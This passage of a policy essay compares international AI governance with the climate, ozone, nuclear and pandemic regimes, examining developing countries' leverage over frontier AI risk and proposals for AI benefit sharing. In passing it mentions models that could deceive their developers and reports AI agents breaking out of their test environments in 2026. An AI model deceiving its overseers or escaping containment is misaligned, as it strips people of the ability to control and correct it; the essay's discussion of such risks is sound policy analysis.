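The G77 as a group ranks frontier risk below development, and the members that have addressed this risk most directly mostly object to letting others decide how to deal with it. Few seem to reject the concern outright. This reading rests mainly on speeches and joint statements, which require little of governments, and it would be much weaker if the G77 opposed a text on frontier models that gave its members a real share in the decisions.

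Barbados may not be typical either. It belongs to AOSIS, which in the climate talks demanded both emission cuts and payment for damage. Small islands could play a similar part in AI, since they would also be exposed to harm from systems they did not build. So far only one of them has hosted a summit on AI.

### Where frontier risk stands at the UN

There are some signs that safety is being absorbed into capacity building. The G77 mentions safe AI mostly as something poorer countries need support for, and much of what participants requested in Bridgetown was capacity. Part of this is sound safety policy. The Scientific Panel found in November that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. But testing in more languages would not necessarily reveal whether a model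 can help make a weapon or deceive its developers, so governments that relied on it alone would miss much of frontier risk.

It is harder to show that frontier risk was sidelined, because it never had much of a place in the Dialogue. The Geneva meeting included it under the safety theme but produced no area of convergence on it.

A shift to other forums is clearer. In September, France took the subject to the Security Council, Finland and Norway won other leaders' support for their own appeal, and the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. Most developing countries have no seat on the Council and are not part of the US-China deal. There is little sign that the G77's demands caused these moves. Getting all UN members to agree is slow, and the United States opposes global governance of AI whatever the G77 asks for.

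Guterres wants to bring the subject back into the universal forum. On 24 November he told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments could first take this up in full session at the second Dialogue, in May 2027. According to the United Nations, the co-chairs of that session are the ambassadors of South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, another small island state. The General Assembly has not yet provided for a third session.

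## Whether the climate precedent applies to AI

In September 2026 António Guterres compared AI with climate change and said that developing countries should have an equal voice on both, Dunya News reported. The same comparison can support a prediction about where AI forums are heading:

1. Blocs of developing countries redirected the climate talks towards adaptation and finance.
2. AI forums resemble the climate talks in the ways that made this possible.
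3. So blocs will redirect AI forums towards access and development, and frontier risk will lose its place.

The first premise is largely true, but the last part of the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true. Mitigation kept its own goals and most of the money after adaptation and finance joined the climate agenda, so if AI forums closely resemble climate talks, new topics should be added without displacing frontier risk. There is reason to think frontier risk could fare worse, because governments wrote mitigation into a treaty in 1992, while nothing obliges an AI summit to discuss frontier risk.

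The second premise is much weaker.

### Whether there is a decision to block

The blocs got most of their power in the climate talks from delaying decisions that other governments wanted, and neither the UN Global Dialogue nor the AI summits make many such decisions. The Dialogue is as open as the climate talks but has produced only a summary. The host of an AI summit chooses whom to invite and can go ahead with whichever guests will sign. The G77 could win a vote in the General Assembly, but a resolution there cannot bind AI companies.

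Velasco and colleagues proposed a reform that would make the summits even less like the climate talks. A committee of leading AI countries would set a multi-year agenda on advanced AI, and the host would choose the agenda only for a broader second track. This would keep frontier risk on the agenda when the host has other priorities. It would also prevent a host from using its control of the agenda to centre the summit on access, as India did in New Delhi.

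AI forums would resemble climate negotiations more closely if governments began negotiating the framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown, because developing countries would then have a text they could refuse to agree to.

### Whether frontier states need anyone else

Developing countries have bargaining power on climate because they produce a large share of emissions and can withhold cuts. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) puts China's share of fossil carbon dioxide emissions at 32%, India's at 8% and the United States' at 13%. Ending all fossil fuel use in the United States, the EU and Japan would still leave more than three quarters of those emissions.

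For AI, the proportions are nearly reversed. The Scientific Panel estimates that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) compared the AI summits with the COPs and found no climate parallel for this concentration. Perlo thought it unlikely that India, Russia or Brazil would ever matter as much for AI as they do for emissions.

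The economist Scott Barrett classifies benefits that the whole world shares according to how many countries must help provide them, as Anomaly (2009) summarises in *Book Review*. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Limiting climate change takes most of the large emitters, but not small ones such as Monaco. Eradicating polio takes every country, because the disease can spread again from any country that fails to eliminate it. A small country's consent is therefore essential for eradicating polio but unnecessary for deflecting an asteroid.

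*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI safety includes all these kinds of public good. One laboratory could discover a better way to check a model and share it with everyone. Common testing standards need wide participation, or developers may move to countries with looser rules. Monitoring has to cover every place where unsafe development could happen. The paper also suggests that the great powers might act as a "privileged group", states that gain enough from safety to provide it whatever others do, though uncoordinated decisions could still lead them to race each other.

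Limiting today's frontier developers is more like deflecting an asteroid, which a few capable states could do alone, than like eradicating polio, which requires every country to take part. If the United States and China imposed the same limits, most other governments could add little. In the earlier example of linkage, the developing state lost its leverage once the frontier state could get the full agreement without it, and most G77 members are now in roughly that position.

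China is the exception, because it works with the G77 and also builds frontier AI. It could refuse limits until poorer countries received computing power. So far it has shown little sign of intending to, and it made its September deal on AI incidents with the United States alone. A serious agreement also could not exempt China as a developing country, as the Kyoto Protocol did, because China's government is one of the two that matter most.

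### Who caused the harm and who owes

The fairness argument in the climate talks depends on responsibility for past emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *World’s biggest historic polluter*, the United States has emitted 542 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, compared with China's 336 billion.

The debt is less one-sided than many people assume. Beynon, Wickstead and Veale (2026) found in *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* that the 23 countries with a formal duty to provide climate finance have produced 36–39% of greenhouse gases since 1850. In an informal poll of Beynon's colleagues and contacts, virtually everyone, including some climate negotiators, guessed at least 60%. But according to the Center for Global Development's *Not Fit for Purpose*, more than 100 of the poorer countries and small islands together produced only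 about 15%, or around 10% without India, so most of the G77's members still have a good claim.

AI has no equivalent of climate debt yet, because frontier risk mainly concerns harm that has not happened, so nobody can add up each country's past share of it. Developing countries can argue instead that a few governments and companies create the risk, earn most of the profit and are best able to reduce it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the climate convention, with its common but differentiated responsibilities, among its models for AI.

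Applied to AI, that principle would put the heaviest duties on frontier developers and their governments. It supports limits on dangerous systems at least as strongly as it supports funding for a data centre in Lusaka. A bloc that took it seriously would have a reason to keep frontier risk on the agenda.

### Visible damage and speed

Governments find it easier to cooperate once they can see the damage. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025), a post on a personal website, argues that overfishing and climate change become easier to deal with as the damage grows. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, would break this pattern because visible consequences would come too late or not at all.

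The events of 2026 are partial evidence against this. AI agents broke out of their test environments in July, and by September leaders were discussing the dangers at the General Assembly. Visible damage may also push the AI agenda in the opposite direction from the climate agenda, since an escaped AI agent strengthens the case for controlling frontier systems rather than the case for adaptation and compensation, which floods strengthen.

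Whether the climate precedent applies to AI depends on which damage people see. If it is mostly fraud and lost jobs, governments will want help with those first. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes four groups of risks in the African Union's 2024 AI strategy: environmental harm, system-level problems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values. None of the four is about losing control of a powerful system.

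AI also advances much faster than developing countries' climate diplomacy did. Adaptation did not gain equal priority with mitigation until Cancún, 18 years after the 1992 convention. At the rates the Scientific Panel reported, AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks would grow three- to eightfold between annual meetings.

A bloc of developing countries can gain leverage in climate talks by holding up the agenda, because other governments want an agreement. This tactic would be weaker in AI talks because AI is developing quickly, and delay would mostly frustrate the people who want limits while companies kept building.

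Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, described climate change as a slow crisis with fairly clear scientific consensus and AI as a fast challenge with none. But governments can negotiate without scientific consensus. Perlo pointed out that governments at the first COP in 1995 rejected earlier efforts as inadequate, years before there was strong agreement that humans were causing climate change.

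### What governments can promise on behalf of companies

A rich government can pay climate finance from its own budget, but the models and computing power that developing countries want mostly belong to companies. Chesterman observed that private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to keeping their digital laws consistent with international human rights law, but they only "call on" companies to respect human rights.

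A government that promised access to AI models in a negotiation would have to buy that access from companies or order them to provide it. Companies may also offer their models in Lagos or Dhaka without any bloc asking, because they expect to make money there. But as with private climate finance, they will probably provide the least where people can pay the least.

### What developing countries hold

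Developing countries do have some leverage over AI, though most of it has obvious limits.

| What they hold | How they could use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Pass UN resolutions, or refuse to join a consensus | Resolutions cannot compel frontier states |
| Markets | Attach safety or access conditions to sales | A supplier can do without most small markets |
| Critical minerals | Ask for technology in return for supply | Sellers need the income, and buyers may find other sources |
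| Data | Charge for health, farming or language data, or restrict its use | Companies already have much of what they need |
| Data-centre sites | Offer land and power for a share of the computing | The advanced chips come from abroad |
| Legitimacy | Refuse to recognise rules that they did not help write | Frontier states can act without their approval |

South Africa has large reserves of platinum-group metals and strong sunshine for solar power. Tech Policy Press' *South Africa Has AI Leverage* argues that the country is giving up this advantage by supplying the metals without meaningful conditions. A single exporter that set conditions could lose business to another, so minerals would give more bargaining power to a group of suppliers that kept to the same terms.

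Sites and markets are even weaker sources of leverage for most of Africa. The continent has about 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, most of it for running models rather than training them, according to SAIIA's *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*. The Diplomatic Insight's *The Structural Exclusion of Global South from AI Governance* notes that Europe could make American companies comply with its data rules because its economy was so large. Even then, Americans kept the expertise and the models.

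The value of legitimacy is harder to judge. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that about 100 states had joined none of the seven most important international AI initiatives, while only the G7 members had joined all seven. Rules made without those 100 states can still govern the companies that build frontier AI, but they will work less well if police, customs officers or bank regulators there have to enforce them.

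The rivalry between the United States and China gives other states another kind of leverage, which mattered less in the climate talks. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India gain influence by delaying commitments, agreeing with each side on selected points and mediating between them. This strategy suits individual states more than a bloc, since each can get a better offer for itself.

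A bloc may also struggle to agree on what to demand. Fudan University researchers divide Global South countries into four types. Most African Union members, for example, put development first, while India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE concentrate on sovereignty. SAIIA proposes that BRICS members bargain together without trying to adopt the same rules.

### How the spread of capability could change this

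A government can stop a developer on its territory from releasing an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. After release, preventing misuse depends partly on the authorities wherever someone might run the model, which makes the problem more like eradicating polio.

If the cost of training AI models keeps falling, more governments will also have somebody on their territory whom only they can regulate. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that training the most expensive models will cost $1 billion by 2027. If the cost of reproducing such a model then fell by two thirds each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would be about $37 million after three years and $4 million after five. Many universities and some criminal groups could afford that.

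Developing countries gained leverage over emissions in much this way. Beynon and colleagues found that these countries produced about half of all greenhouse gases emitted since 1850, but just over 60% of those emitted since 1990. By the time of the Paris Agreement, a treaty that left them out could not have worked.

The climate parallel is incomplete because developers keep producing new AI capabilities, and the newest remain in a few laboratories while older ones spread. The states leading in AI might also forbid open releases, which would be cheaper than paying for worldwide cooperation. Developing countries' consent will matter most for capabilities that are still dangerous after they become cheap, such as help with making biological weapons.

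### The AI counterpart of adaptation

If limits on frontier developers correspond to mitigation, the counterpart of adaptation is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "societal resilience", the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. It would include work on at least four kinds of harm:

- **Cyberattacks:** updated software, backups and practised emergency plans
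- **Fraud:** checks that delay an unusual payment until the customer confirms it by another route
- **Biological threats:** screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and systems that detect outbreaks early
- **Job loss:** unemployment support and retraining

Job loss is not a frontier risk as defined here, but the other three can be if the harm is severe enough and the most capable systems make it more likely. The safety report presents resilience as a layer of defence that complements technical safeguards, but it found that current resilience efforts are uneven and largely untested.

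Unlike a sea wall, some of this work can protect people in other countries. DNA screening in one country can prevent an outbreak in another, for example, so rich states have a selfish reason to pay for such work.

Suppose a group of public hospitals in a lower-income country has old software and one person in charge of security. An aid programme pays for updates, offline copies of patient records and separate computer networks, so that an attack on the billing system cannot reach intensive care. It also trains staff and gives them AI tools that detect intrusions, an example of the "AI-enhanced cyber defence" discussed in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025).

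All of this is ordinary development work, since the hospitals would lose fewer records and be better able to use AI for diagnosis. It also reduces frontier risk by limiting what an AI-assisted attacker can do. If staff report unusual attacks and clusters of disease, other countries get an earlier warning.

Suppose the hospitals suffer four serious attacks a year, and each disables the record system for ten days, for a total of 40 days. The programme cuts each outage to two days and the total to eight. Then a new model makes attacks five times as frequent. The total returns to 40 days, though it would have been 200 without the programme. These figures are invented, and outages would overlap in practice, but the example shows why resilience is worth having. It also shows why resilience can't replace limits on developers, because the hospitals can't control the number of attacks.

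*Power Couple?* (2026) summarises climate research on adaptation and mitigation, which found that some adaptation is unavoidable but that warming can outstrip people's capacity to adapt if nobody cuts emissions. Some frontier AI risks exceed that capacity sooner. Although a doctor can catch an AI system's wrong diagnosis, a hospital can't stop a system that has escaped its developer's control in another country.

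### Sidelining, addition or a decision by the great powers

Frontier risk could be sidelined even by a bloc less organised than the G77 is on climate. No treaty or permanent agenda item protects it, and no group of developing countries has demanded action on it year after year, as small islands did for mitigation. A focus on resilience could make sidelining even easier, because a government can fund hospital security and call it AI safety without addressing frontier risk.

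Those who expect coalitions to add to the agenda can cite the climate record, and they can argue that AI is an easier case. In climate talks, the G77 included oil exporters and large emitters with their own pollution to defend. Few of its members have a frontier AI laboratory, so limits on a handful of American and Chinese developers would do most of them little harm. They would have reason to object if the limits also kept useful models or chips from them, which is the gatekeeping Pakistan warned about. A typical member with secure access gains from frontier safety and has no obvious interest in blocking it.

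On the third view, the precedent is misleading because great powers decide what happens. A commentary from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes four competing models of AI governance in July 2026: the UN Dialogue, China's new organisation, the American-led Pax Silica, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body that would test frontier models before they reached the American market. Only the Dialogue gave the G77 a place as a bloc. Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions require a crisis. If so, frontier risk will return to the agenda when a disaster frightens Washington and Beijing, whatever developing countries ask for.

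So far, this view explains the AI summits better than the others do, since frontier risk faded from the agenda when the governments that had championed it stopped pressing for it. But it assumes that only a few governments will continue to matter. Developing countries could do little today to stop two determined frontier states from limiting their own developers. If dangerous capabilities spread and enforcement comes to depend on many more countries, the climate talks, where developing countries mostly added issues to the agenda, will become a better guide.

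## Earlier treaties that paired control of a danger with access to a technology

In three treaties outside the climate talks, weaker states agreed to help contain a danger in return for money or technology: the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the 2025 WHO Pandemic Agreement. Several proposals for AI borrow from these treaties. The Montreal Protocol has nearly eliminated the chemicals it first covered. The NPT has lasted, but many members believe the other side never did what it promised. Governments have not yet finished negotiating the pandemic bargain.

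### How China and India joined the ozone treaty

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that harms living things. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy this layer. The Montreal Protocol set a timetable for cutting CFCs and similar chemicals, and developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply.

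China and India still refused to join. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) explains that both expected developed countries to pay, since those countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs. India also feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make. In 1989 China proposed an international fund.

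China and India used only a small share of the world's CFCs at the time, so their leverage came from how much they might produce later. China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four followed the Montreal Protocol's rules.

Governments agreed on a fund in London in June 1990. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) sets out the terms:

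- Developed countries pay "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, on top of their other aid.
- Each donor's share follows the formula for UN dues.
- Developing and developed countries have equal numbers on the committee that runs the fund.
- If members cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group.
- A developing country that cannot comply because money or technology has not arrived can notify the others, who may not start non-compliance proceedings until they have considered its case.

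An incremental cost is the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory was going to spend $1 million on new equipment anyway, but equipment that works without CFCs costs $1.4 million. The fund would pay the $400,000 difference.

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. Members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Donors also made some of their money depend on who joined. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major users took part.

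When the meeting adopted the terms, the Indian and Chinese delegates each promised to recommend the amended treaty to their governments. According to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament, China announced a year later that it would join. India followed in 1992. Pfluger concludes that the money, the technology and the threat of trade sanctions together outweighed India's objections. Since all three applied at once, the case can't show whether the fund alone would have been enough.

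### What the ozone fund paid for

By 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion, the committee had approved $4.49 billion for projects and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, or 76% of the pledges. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that 144 developing countries have received help and phased out about 510,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys. The fund paid out roughly $7,600 per weighted tonne, though some of that money went to other things. Worldwide, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

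Some donors paid late even though their shares were fixed. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reported that France, the UK, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their payments in 1992. But members set a new budget every three years, and the fund kept going.

Members report their production, imports and exports every year, and scientists can check the reports against measurements of the atmosphere. In 2018 they found that emissions of one CFC were rising although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

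The Montreal Protocol's checks have gaps. EIA (2025), a group that investigates environmental crime, complained that production of HCFCs, which replaced many CFCs, had exceeded reported consumption every year since 2014. Exports or unreported use might explain the difference. In November 2026, members discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on the terms for host countries.

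Another group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty in Kigali to cut them too. China and India ended decades of collaboration during those negotiations, and Yang found that their split divided the rest of the developing world. India, Pakistan, Iran and seven other countries got a later schedule. Even so, almost all members have met their first HFC targets, and world production peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

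The fund's experts estimate that it needs between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. On 7 November, members agreed on only $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The $360 million in new contributions is the lowest since the fund's first three years, judging by the budgets listed in TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). The secretariat calls the package adequate, and donors have some excuse for paying less because earlier money went unspent. It is too early to tell whether the shortfall will cause developing countries to miss HFC targets.

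### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France and the UK. The other members promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, with access to equipment and knowledge, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

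The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, and member states fund them through their regular dues. In 2024 its staff made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites, according to the IAEA. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they reached a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where they applied safeguards. The other 15 had an outdated type of agreement, designed for countries with little or no nuclear material, that gives inspectors too little access to reach a conclusion.

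For 92 states, inspectors could vouch only for the nuclear material that governments had declared and could not yet rule out hidden material, according to IAEA text reproduced by Energy Jobline (2025).

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty probably helped keep the number low, although American security guarantees also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

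Developing countries' most tangible benefit is the IAEA's technical cooperation, which includes supplying mammography machines and training cancer specialists. The agency proposed 452 projects for 2026–27, according to AllMind's summary of an IAEA report. Contributions to the fund are voluntary, and by the end of October 2025 it had received €70.6 million, or 72.1% of the year's target. The ozone fund, which has a much narrower purpose, had about three times as much to spend each year in 2024–2026.

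Technical cooperation is also a weak reward for giving up nuclear weapons, since any IAEA member can receive it, including India and Pakistan.

### Supply controls and the promise to disarm

Civilian nuclear technology can help a country build a bomb. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device that used plutonium from a research reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on nuclear exports.

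Many developing countries complained that a group of supplier countries was taking back the access to nuclear technology promised in Article IV. Their complaint gained force in 2008, when the group exempted India, which had never signed the treaty, from an important restriction that still applied to some countries that had signed. Iran Daily, a state-owned newspaper, makes a version of this argument, saying that countries pursuing peaceful nuclear technology meet with distrust.

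The IAEA's board has found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, so Iran is a poor example of a compliant country being denied nuclear technology. The general complaint about access is still fair, but suppliers also have a real problem, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they run for longer, for a weapon. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping in AI comes from a similar conflict between access and control.

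Five nuclear-armed states promised to disarm under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the promise has no deadline or target, and no inspectors check it. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals as the Cold War ended. None of the five has given up its weapons.

The other members had their best chance to press for more in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ended. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for new promises, including work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. After that, they could no longer threaten to let the treaty expire. The treaty's 2015 review conference failed over a proposal to discuss the Middle East zone.

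The review conferences of 2022 and 2026 failed as well. According to diplomats in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted that the text say Iran could never seek a nuclear weapon. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each of the three failures on a single regional dispute. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds wider disagreements, over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

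### Pathogen samples in exchange for vaccines

Scientists who want to make a vaccine against a new disease need samples of the pathogen or its genetic sequence, but the country that provides them may be among the last to get the vaccine. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples for this reason in 2007, after learning that a foreign company had used one to develop a vaccine. WHO members responded in 2011 with a sharing arrangement that covers only influenza.

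The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025, would extend the exchange to other pathogens. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make, as they make them. They would donate at least half of that share and provide the rest at affordable prices.

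None of this is in force. Governments left the details to an annex, and the agreement opens for signature only after they adopt that annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications. This builds issue linkage into the treaty, because rich countries cannot bring the other parts into force until the exchange is settled.

Members missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries want users to sign binding contracts when they get access. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan write for the Third World Network, which supports that demand, but the demand makes sense because anyone can copy a genetic sequence, so a country that has shared one has nothing left to withhold.

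In September, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system would cover and which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, *WHO*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments now aim to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left the WHO, which could reduce the supply of vaccines even if the other countries agree.

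### Four conditions for a durable bargain

Four conditions help explain why the ozone bargain did much better than the nuclear one. The table also covers the climate regime and the pandemic exchange that governments have planned.

| Condition | Ozone | Nuclear | Pandemic | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow control that others can check | Yes | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Payment tied to compliance | Yes | No | Undecided | Mostly no |
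| Recipients help run the fund | Yes | Partly | Undecided | Yes |
| Access does not spread the danger | Mostly | Only for some technology | Partly | Mostly |

A narrow control gives both sides something definite to check. The ozone treaty began with eight chemicals, which came from a limited number of factories. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, but only at sites they are allowed to inspect. A duty to share pathogen samples is harder to enforce, because a government can hide an outbreak for weeks before anyone else notices.

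Tying payment to compliance reduces the risk that one side takes its benefit and then stops cooperating. The ozone fund pays for particular factories to stop using particular chemicals, so donors know what they are paying for. A recipient can also seek relief from its own obligations if the money doesn't arrive. Under the NPT, a country that gave up nuclear weapons in 1970 got no such protection against broken promises on disarmament. Contracts signed at the point of access would give countries that share pathogens some of this protection.

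It matters that recipients help run the ozone fund, partly because the fund covers "agreed incremental costs" and those who agree on the costs have wide discretion over what counts. China, Cuba and Togo were among the seven developing countries on the fund's committee in 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Developing countries also have seats on the IAEA's board, but the nuclear suppliers decide on exports among themselves.

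The nuclear bargain could not meet the fourth condition. Nuclear techniques for cancer treatment and crop research are safe to share, but enrichment plants are not. A refrigerator without CFCs cannot damage the ozone layer, though HFCs showed that a substitute can bring a new danger. In the pandemic exchange, vaccines are safe to share, but the samples and sequences provided in return could help somebody make a weapon.

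Three treaties, one of them unfinished, are not enough to prove that a bargain needs all four conditions. The NPT has lasted 56 years without meeting most of them, probably because few countries want their neighbours to have nuclear weapons. The ozone treaty also addressed an easier problem. Pfluger points out that industry found affordable substitutes fairly quickly, and that consumers did not care which coolant their refrigerator used as long as it worked.

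### What the climate regime lacked

The climate regime met the last two conditions fairly well. Developing countries hold most of the seats on the boards of the adaptation and loss and damage funds, and a solar farm or a sea wall adds little to global warming. The regime did not meet the first two. Emissions come from power stations, vehicles, farms and forests in every country, and under the Paris Agreement each government chooses its own target. Some funds pay for specific emission cuts, but no donor owes a fixed share, and total climate finance has fallen short of what developing countries counted on.

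Under the 1990 ozone amendment, developing countries' ability to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of financial cooperation and technology transfer. Article 4.7 of the 1992 climate convention makes nearly the same link. The ozone treaty backs it with assessed contributions and a procedure for countries that donors have failed to support, while the climate convention includes the principle but neither mechanism.

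The climate regime has no trade ban on countries that stay out, and its parties never agreed on how to vote on finance. A rule requiring a two-thirds majority, with support from both developed and developing countries, might have settled some of their funding disputes.

Donors did not want the ozone fund to set a precedent. In London in 1990, a country identified in the record only as a major potential contributor warned against treating it as one, and the amendment leaves open what governments might arrange for other environmental problems. Cost was probably the main reason. The parties noted in the preamble that the sum the ozone treaty needed was predictable, so promising to cover all agreed costs was fairly safe. In 2024, developed countries provided and mobilised about as much climate finance every ten days, on average, as the ozone fund has paid out in more than three decades.

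## Bargains that could keep both frontier risk and development on the agenda

Frontier states could offer developing countries computing power, money, testing tools or votes in return for help with frontier risk. Researchers have studied such exchanges since 2023, mostly under the name "AI benefit sharing". In each exchange, the side that receives its benefit first could then default, so the order of delivery matters a great deal.

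### The research on benefit sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or wider benefits. A government or company can share the resources used to make AI (such as computing power, data and skilled people), access to finished systems, or the profits. Money is the most flexible, since a country could spend it on needs other than AI, such as clinics. Computing power and models are easier to use in a safety bargain, because the provider can often stop supplying them.

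In 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would offer membership and safe technology to countries that accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Sharing the AI Windfall* made a similar case to the US government, which could offer monitored access to private models. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one of three pillars of benefit sharing, alongside redistribution and technology transfer.

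Dennis and colleagues seriously doubt whether any of this is needed or feasible. The market may spread AI without help. In January 2025, a month's moderate use of a leading Anthropic model cost about $18, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia, but prices were falling fast and many good models were free to download. Governments may also refuse to pay, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. Computing power is of little use without engineers, electricity and an internet connection, and about a third of the world's people did not have a reliable one.

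They also worry that sharing could spread dangerous capabilities, be undermined by rivalry between the leading states, or be used to coerce recipients. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise stresses how much US-China rivalry affects who benefits from AI. A frontier state that shares for strategic reasons will tend to choose useful allies and promising customers, which are not usually the poorest countries.

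### Access in return for safety rules

In the simplest bargain, a frontier state arranges access to computing power or models, and the recipient adopts agreed safety rules, such as refusing to host developers who are trying to avoid tests elsewhere. A recipient that passes its law first may never get the access, while one that gets access first may pass the law but never enforce it. Both sides can limit their potential losses by delivering in instalments.

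The form of access matters because a country that receives chips can keep them and nobody can recall an open model, whereas a cloud provider can look for suspiciously large training runs and cut off a user. Dennis and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring and "structured access", in which people use a model through an interface that limits how far they can modify it. Such controlled access largely answers the objection that access spreads dangerous capability, because a ministry that runs a crop-disease service doesn't need its own copy of a frontier model. It is much less satisfying for a country that wants its own AI industry.

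Control over access also makes the recipient vulnerable to coercion, and Dennis and colleagues describe two forms of it. A frontier state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to lift the restriction as a "benefit". Or it could wait until a country's public services depended on a foreign model, then threaten to withdraw it. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping covers both.

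In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) asked the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access. Such a guarantee would be worth little unless it listed the grounds for cutting a country off, required notice, and left the decision to someone other than the supplier.

Companies own the models, so governments would have to buy access for other countries or lend them the money to buy it. Governments have done little of this so far. The US Export-Import Bank, for example, authorised less than $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. Companies may agree to low prices to win customers, and a signed supply contract is easier to enforce than a pledge at a summit.

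Promises about future profits are less reliable. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and intended the rest to go to a non-profit, but by January 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap.

### A fund that also pays for testing and incident response

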